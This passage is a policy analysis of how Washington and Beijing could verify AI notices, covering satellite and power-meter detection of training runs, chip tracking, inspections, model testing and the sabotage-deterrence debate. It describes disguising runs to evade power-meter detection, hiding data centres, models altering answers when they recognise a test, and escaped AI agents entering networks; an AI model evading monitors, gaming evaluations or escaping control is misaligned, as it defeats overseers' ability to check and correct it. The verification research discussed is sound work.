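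A large data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. They rely on a single image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to set a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

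Whether a notifiable training run would exceed that limit depends on its length and the chips it uses. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 American order, lasts 100 days on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including each chip's share of the cooling and other equipment.

1. The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
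2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. Spread over 100 days, the work occupies about 29,000 chips.
4. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips draw about 40 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about one kilowatt per chip would give 29 megawatts. Either way, a site built for this run would draw well over the 10-megawatt limit. A slower run, more efficient chips or a split between several sites could bring each site below the limit.

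At the largest sites, satellite images can reveal the data centre but not what its chips are doing. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. The run would use about 4% of that. On the same assumptions, the site would hold about 676,000 chips, which could finish the run in just over four days, carry out 23 such runs side by side in 100 days, or spend the 100 days answering customers' questions. The satellite image would look much the same in each case.

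Images can still expose some false notices. If Beijing announced a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a site with cooling for only five megawatts, Washington would know that something in the notice was wrong.

A state could also hide a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites would probably help to reveal the construction of an underwater site, but that a finished one would be much harder to detect. Disguising a data centre as an ordinary building would be easier than hiding it underwater. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The run in the calculation needs 29,000 chips, which is within that range.

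### Power data

Utility records can reveal a building that draws a large, steady amount of electricity, but other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 such mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

A power meter at the site could reveal more by detecting training runs. During training, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second, which inspectors could clamp to an incoming cable outside the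 operator's control. In simulations, the detector recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large run.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the readings over a whole day, which lowers the false-alarm rate to around 0.1%. They also tried eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective hid it in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, runs using the two strongest disguises needed 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same result.

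These figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre, because the team had no measurements from a real one. The meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so some other periodic work would also trigger it.

The simulated run drew 90% of the peak power used by the site's AI work. At the largest real site, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 4% of the power and look more like the small background runs that the detector has to ignore. Inspectors might solve this by metering each hall or rack separately, but the owner would have to let them much further inside.

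### Counting chips

Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their main components, so inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner.

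Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were like the ones in the calculation, they would be enough for about 34 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, so an error that is small relative to the global inventory can still exceed the number of chips needed for a single run.

Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is or what it is doing. Chip counts are more useful for setting an upper limit on the size of a run. If the recipient knew that a company owned only 5,000 such chips, it could reject a notice of a 29,000-chip run, or at least ask whose chips the company was renting.

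### Inspectors and records

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and identify their type. Scher and Thiergart propose using inspections and continuous monitoring to rule out sites with too few chips, or the wrong kind, for a large training run, so that those sites need no further checks. They warn that this becomes less reliable as developers get better at combining small clusters for one large run.

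Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. They would need records from the developer, including its code, its data and copies of the model saved during training. They could then repeat randomly chosen segments of the training run, as in the example with 1,000 segments. Few companies would let a rival government read these records, because they contain most of what a competitor would want to steal.

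Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors' government would supply and secure the chips, while the developer's government would control everything that left the building, ideally only a yes or no answer. A developer might still forge a record of a computation it had never performed, and researchers are still developing tests to catch this.

A correct record of one run also doesn't show what the other chips were doing. Inspectors could add up all the declared work at a site and compare it with what its chips could have done. At the 946-megawatt site, 676,000 chips provide 67.6 million chip-days in 100 days. If the inspectors' estimate had a margin of error of 5%, an invented but plausible figure, they could miss 3.4 million chip-days, which is more than the whole run of 10²⁶ FLOP used.

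### Devices on or beside chips

A chip could record what it computes. Some AI chips already have features that let them run only approved system software and sign a statement of what they computed. Inspectors who trusted these features would have the most precise evidence, without seeing the developer's code.

Each government would have to trust chips that the other side operates and may have designed. Security researchers have often broken similar chip features. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Many such flaws are impossible to fix after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

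Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both governments can examine them and attach them to existing chips. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a sensor measures power use or heat. But the strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips, and precise monitoring could take millions of devices. The host government would also want proof that a device was not being used to spy on it.

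In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that, until researchers made substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around both devices on chips and devices beside them. Kimpson and colleagues took one step towards that progress with simulations published in October 2026, and they plan to take measurements from real hardware next. An incident channel that opens in 2027 could not depend on such devices.

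### People who know

Secrets are harder to keep when many people know them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's first paper on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably omit the staff who build and maintain the data centres. A whistleblower programme would give these people a confidential way to report an undeclared run, and inspectors could interview them within limits agreed by both governments. Neither method needs new technology, and both could reveal hidden sites as well as false statements about known ones.

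Nobody knows how well this would work against a state that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that an employer could not tell who had spoken. Neither Beijing nor Washington seems at all likely to let the other's officials hold such meetings at domestic laboratories merely to support a voluntary exchange of notices. As AI takes over more research work, fewer people may also know about each run.

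Both governments will use their intelligence agencies to check notices whatever the agreement says, and they don't need each other's permission to do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But a government that finds a discrepancy through intelligence may be unable to raise it without exposing its source.

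### Testing the model

Washington could check the danger rating in Beijing's hypothetical release notice by testing the published model from 12 March, but it would have to rely on the rating for the ten days before that.

A model that stays on its developer's servers is harder to judge. Outsiders can send it test questions, but a dishonest company might recognise the test and change the answers. Testing before release would require special access. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used chips with security features to keep both the model and the test questions confidential. The participants came from friendly countries, and the chips may not be secure enough for use between rivals.

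No test of one model can show that a developer has no other, more dangerous model, so even perfect testing would leave completeness unresolved.

### Which notices are useful unchecked

Baker and colleagues point out that a claim to have carried out a particular computation need only be checked for correctness, but a claim that something has not happened must also be checked for completeness. The table applies this distinction to the notices that Washington and Beijing might exchange.

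| Notice | What the recipient can check alone | What it cannot check alone | Value if unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent has entered your networks | Whether the agent left traces there | Whether somebody ordered the intrusion | High |
| A company will release a model on a stated date | Whether the model appears | How dangerous it is, until testing is possible | Fairly high |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP has begun at a named site | Whether the site exists and is large enough | The size and purpose of the run | Modest |
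| A laboratory accident has ended without effects abroad | Usually nothing | Whether the danger is really over | Low to modest |
| No large run is under way | Nothing conclusive | Almost everything | Close to none |

A warning about an escaped agent gives the recipient evidence to look for on its own machines. If its engineers find that evidence, the recipient can block the agent without deciding whether it trusts the sender. Otherwise, they have spent a few hours searching.

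An assurance that no large training run is under way gives the recipient nothing to check. A government hiding a run would send the same assurance as an honest one, so it is very weak evidence that there is no run.

Even an imperfect search by the recipient can change its estimate of whether a hidden run exists. As an invented example, suppose Washington puts the chance of a hidden Chinese run at 10% and believes its satellites and spies would discover such a run 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.90), or about 4%. This calculation doesn't rely on Beijing's assurance.

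If a notice and the evidence disagree, the recipient can first ask for an explanation. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control recommend a standing commission of experts for this purpose. The stronger responses they discuss, from a focused investigation to switching off data centres, assume duties that neither government has accepted. The proposed AI dialogue could handle requests for clarification without new inspection rights.

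### What a cap would demand

Limits on AI development need much stronger checks. The clearest example is the 2025 draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people because they think such AI could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

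The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the run in the calculation. An international coalition led by the United States and China would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce these limits, the coalition would:

- locate existing AI chips, using intelligence, company reports, power data, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites;
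- track every new chip from production onwards;
- give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, at least at first;
- forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site;
- restrict research that could make AI more capable with less computation, and interview researchers to check that they comply.

To enforce the limit of 16 chips, inspectors would have to find very small clusters. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴. They would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly 1/1,800 of the power used by the 40-megawatt run. Koopmanschap and Barten find that even 100 H100s would fit into a shipping container with ordinary-looking cooling, so satellites would be almost useless at this scale. The treaty would depend on tracking chips and on people willing to report violations.

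The cap needs this much monitoring because a single hidden project could defeat it, and a country that had stopped its own large runs would fall behind if its rival cheated. Exchanging notices does not require either country to give up any projects. If one fails to announce a run, the other is about as well informed as it was before the arrangement, unless it had treated silence as proof that nothing was happening. Washington and Beijing could therefore start exchanging notices with the methods they already have, as long as neither relaxed its defences because the other had sent nothing.

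Scher and colleagues would introduce their treaty in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures, which could include notices. The two governments could also invite each other to test a power meter at one volunteer data centre in each country, to learn how often it raised false alarms before either had to rely on it.

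## Whether either side would tell the truth and be believed

Whatever checks the recipient can make, the sender still decides whether to send a notice and how truthful to make it. In a simple model, a state sends a notice when it expects doing so to prevent more harm than the disclosure causes.

### An invented choice

Suppose a company has begun a large training run, and its government is deciding whether to tell the rival. Without a notice, there is a chance *p* that the rival will mistake the run for something more threatening and react, causing harm *H*. The notice would give away part of the company's technical lead, worth *D*. It would also create a chance *q* that the rival uses the information to steal from the project or sabotage it, at a cost of *S*. If the notice is sure to prevent the misreading, the government should send it when:

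*pH* > *D* + *qS*

The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units. A notice that prevents a 5% chance of a misreading that would do 1,000 units of harm is worth 50 units. The full notice gives the run's location, size and expected capability, while the short one gives only its dates and general purpose.

| | Full notice | Short notice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | 50 | 50 |
| Lost lead | 30 | 10 |
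| Expected cost of interference | 10% of 300 = 30 | 5% of 300 = 15 |
| Total cost | 60 | 25 |
| Net result of sending | −10 | +25 |

The government sends the short notice but would not send the full one. If an agreement accepted only full notices, the rival would receive none, so negotiators who demand more detail can end up with less information.

The short notice is worth sending even if it prevents only 60% of misreadings, because 60% of 50 is 30, which exceeds 25. The full notice becomes worth sending if the chance of a misreading rises above 6%, as it might when the two countries are already in a dispute.

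A dishonest government could instead understate the size of the run. If the rival believes it, the lie is as calming as the truth would be and reveals nothing. The expected loss from lying is the chance of discovery times the damage from discovery. If that damage is 200, lying has a smaller expected loss than sending the short, true notice whenever the chance of discovery is below 12.5%. Better checks would make discovery more likely, so they would make governments more honest as well as better informed.

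Neither government knows the probabilities in this model, and they are not independent, since a notice that alarms the rival could make both a hostile reaction and sabotage more likely. The model also assumes that the rival believes the message. It covers a single decision, whereas governments that expect to exchange notices for years also have a reputation to protect. It leaves out harm to people in other countries, and it treats the state as one decision-maker, although the company bears most of the harm from a lost lead and the government gets most of the benefit of avoiding a crisis.

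### Technical secrets and weaknesses

A government may stay silent to protect its companies' lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's developers attributed the lower cost partly to better algorithms, and that senior American officials said the model had surprised them. If a company's advantage lies in its methods, its government can protect that advantage and still give notice by disclosing the date and the danger but not how the company trained the model.

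This protection is incomplete, because competitors can learn from even a date and a danger rating what is possible and how soon they will face it. McGuire told a panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. In a race that close, a few weeks' warning could be valuable to a competitor. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for a slowdown in September 2026, wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger", The Straits Times reports.

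An incident warning can also expose a weakness, such as the remote-login flaw in the invented warning to Beijing. A government that uses the same software in its own power grid would be especially reluctant to describe the flaw to a rival. It could protect itself by withholding the details until the software's maker fixes the flaw, but that would leave the recipient exposed in the meantime.

### Would a notice invite sabotage?

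*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the most detailed case for expecting sabotage, arguing that states may disable a rival's dangerous AI project before the rival can finish it. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and answers its critics. If only one country had superintelligence, in the researchers' narrower sense of the word, it might quickly develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully. They would also be in danger if the country lost control of its AI. Either way, they would have a strong reason to stop the project. They would also have the means, because frontier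 data centres are large and hard to hide, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile.

Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to cyberattacks or the physical destruction of data centres. If every government expects its rivals to respond this way to a bid for dominance, none should dare to make one. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The main difference is that a state practising MAIM would act before a rival gained dominance, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack.

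Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the clearest reason to intervene is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. If a government gave notice that a company was using its models widely to do AI research, a rival could conclude that this point was near. Governments would therefore have another reason to withhold this notice, which is already one of the hardest to negotiate.

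Supporters of MAIM nevertheless want more transparency. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. A notice could show that an alarming data centre was only answering customers' questions. But if a government gave notice of its harmless projects, its rival would be more suspicious of any project without one. A government with a dangerous project would also know that a truthful notice could make the project a target, so it would have a strong reason to lie or say nothing.

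Critics dispute whether the threat would work. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, and thinks each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete control.

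*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford, is another critique. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

Arnold focuses on what each rival can see of the other's work. American analysts might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence and recommend sabotage. They might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. More spying would help, but spies who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival would struggle to tell monitoring from theft.

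*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make matters worse. If laboratories became very hard to hack or infiltrate, a state would lose the early, less violent steps it could take against them and could threaten them only with missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of the race with or without MAIM. They also say deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. David Abecassis objects that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, which is too short to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

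Mazarr's objection is strongest against a campaign of missile strikes and weaker against covert interference, which might not require hundreds of targets. Nobody has shown how quickly automated research would produce superintelligence, so the dispute over a sudden leap remains open. A government can decide whether to send a notice without settling that dispute. In the hypothetical case, a 10% chance of interference was enough to keep the sender from giving the full notice.

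Mazarr suggests that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The promise would be easy to make, but neither side could check it until the other broke it. He also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of a country's AI infrastructure, which would make sabotage harder but would make notices harder to verify.

A more practical remedy is to notify the rival of a model's release rather than the start of its training. Once training is over and the developer has stored copies of the weights in several places, destroying a data centre no longer eliminates the model. The later notice therefore puts the project in less danger, though it gives the rival less time to prepare.

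### Blame, false comfort and threats

A government that reports an accident also exposes its companies to lawsuits and prosecution abroad. The two governments could agree that a notice is not an admission of fault and that they will not use it in court. They could also leave the developer's name out of the first message. However, legislators might still demand sanctions, and the victim's investigators might identify the developer from traces the agent left.

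False reassurance is harder to prevent, because a government may be mistaken as well as dishonest. If a developer wrongly believed that an escaped agent was no longer running, its government could repeat the claim while a copy was still active on a server abroad. A government could also lie about its progress. Arnold considers it rational for China to understate how advanced its AI is, both to avoid sabotage and to win the race. An American government that feared sabotage would have the same motive.

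The usual remedy is for the sender to separate what it knows from what it assumes and to correct mistakes promptly. The recipient should also keep searching its networks after it receives an assurance, which is harder when the search is expensive and a minister wants to announce that the danger has passed.

Some governments might instead exaggerate to deter a rival or win a concession in trade talks. A notice that a model can break into power grids helps the recipient prepare, but it also demonstrates the sender's strength. The channel could also carry deliberate threats, since Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal when they would resort to more severe sabotage.

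An agreed danger scale and a fixed form would leave less room for threats. Sending a notice for every model above a certain level would help even more. If Washington had reported every such model for two years, Beijing could recognise another notice as routine, even during a confrontation over Taiwan. If it were the first notice Washington had ever sent, Chinese officials might reasonably ask why it arrived that week. Even with routine reporting, a developer could time the release itself to put pressure on the rival.

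A sender can be tempted to understate its capabilities for fear of sabotage and, at the same time, to exaggerate them in the hope of deterring an attack. The recipient therefore cannot correct a doubtful notice by assuming that the sender always errs in the same direction.

### Why each government suspects the other

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule on overseas data centres. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the new rule deals with Chinese companies that rent such chips in other countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to any data centre that it knows will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing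 power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre's owner later uses them to provide this access.

The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is far below the scale of frontier training. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule requires a licence for the sales but does not ban them. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. For all six countries, the rule has exceptions for some buyers.

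The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Commerce Department says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote it. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. Chinese officials would therefore discuss openness about AI with a department that is trying to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can use.

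American export controls give Beijing a specific reason to withhold notices of training runs. If it told Washington where a Chinese company was training a model and with how much computing power, American officials could use the notice to look for smuggled chips, or for chips rented in Malaysia without a license. Washington could promise not to use notices for enforcement, but Congress and the Commerce Department would find it hard to ignore evidence that someone had broken American law. A release notice without hardware details would avoid most of the problem.

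American suspicions about copied models create a similar difficulty. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among them. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", and China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times.

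For its notices to be credible, Beijing has to show that it knows what happens inside Chinese AI companies. But the more it shows this, the less plausible it is that it knew nothing about large-scale copying. It could ease this problem by reporting only dangers and incidents, not how a company built its model, though American officials might still read such a notice for signs of copied abilities. The two presidents still agreed to establish the incident channel 17 days after the accusation of copying.

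Chinese analysts also suspect that American proposals are meant to keep China behind. Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, and George Chen says it considers Washington's "zero sum" mindset the main problem. Transparency can therefore seem to favor the stronger side, which learns how close its rival is and where to direct new controls, while the weaker side learns mainly that it is behind.

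The two countries also benefit differently from secrecy. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones. If so, Beijing may already know much of what an American notice would contain, whereas Washington would learn more from a Chinese one. On the other hand, China would give up relatively little by giving notice of open-weight releases, but more by giving notice of training.

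Washington worries that Beijing will suspend the channel in a dispute, as it has suspended military talks, or demand concessions for keeping it open. The obvious concession would be access to American chips. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any such exchange, including one in which China would restrict its open models in return for better chips. They also warn Washington against using the talks to press for those restrictions, because Beijing would see this as a hidden attempt to make its companies less competitive.

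Even a better agreement could not rule out either government suspending the channel. The channel currently depends heavily on two leaders. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Regular use by technical staff could make the channel more useful to both bureaucracies, and so make them less willing to abandon it. Each side should still plan its defences as though the messages might stop. That would also reduce what the other side could demand for continuing them.

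### How much to ask of the talks

The American experts who want a dialogue disagree about whether it should involve bargaining. McGuire's goal is the most ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Unlike a notice, such limits could prevent a dangerous model from being built. But McGuire also wants to tighten export controls, separately from these talks, to keep the American lead as large as possible. Beijing would have to accept limits from a government openly trying to widen its lead. McGuire himself told the panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows.

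MacCarthy and Schonander want "parallel" action instead of negotiation, following a recommendation by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt tests and safeguards because it found them useful at home, then tell the other what it had learned. They cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. Neither country made its policy depend on the other's, so the two sides had to negotiate only when and where to announce it.

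This approach greatly reduces the problem of cheating, because neither side gives anything up in exchange for the other's promise. But it cannot produce steps that make sense only if both sides take them. In the invented case, sending the full notice instead of the short one leaves the sender 35 units worse off. The sender would do so only under a bargain in which the rival also sent a full notice, and only if the extra detail it received was worth more than 35 units.

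Triolo's suggested crisis mechanism falls between these two positions and would not be arms control. Its red lines could let each government know in advance which events would provoke the other. But the two governments would have to agree on those red lines, and MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments should rebuild some trust first. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful when tensions are high.

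In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two Chinese scholars favour practical cooperation but put different conditions on it. Xiao Qian wants better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussions of testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. She also asks Washington to change its outlook, arguing that cooperation becomes politically difficult if the United States treats every AI advance as a loss for one side.

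Sun Chenghao is more cautious about openness. He thinks mutual transparency is difficult in the near term because nuclear and other strategic weapons are sensitive, verification is a problem, and the two sides lack trust. He would start with less sensitive work, such as a shared way of grading risks that cross borders. For military AI, he proposes that the two sides examine nuclear systems step by step to find where AI creates danger. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Neither scholar's essay proposes advance notice of training runs.

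Other observers expect little more than an exchange of views for now. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risks is the "low-hanging fruit".

An incident channel is compatible with all these views, because a government can benefit from sending a warning even if the other side offers nothing in return. Some release notices could also start unilaterally, with Washington telling Beijing about a major American release a few days ahead. Washington would lose very little if Beijing didn't reciprocate, and if Beijing replied with similar notices about Chinese open-weight models, both sides would gain some evidence of good faith before either had to bargain over training runs.
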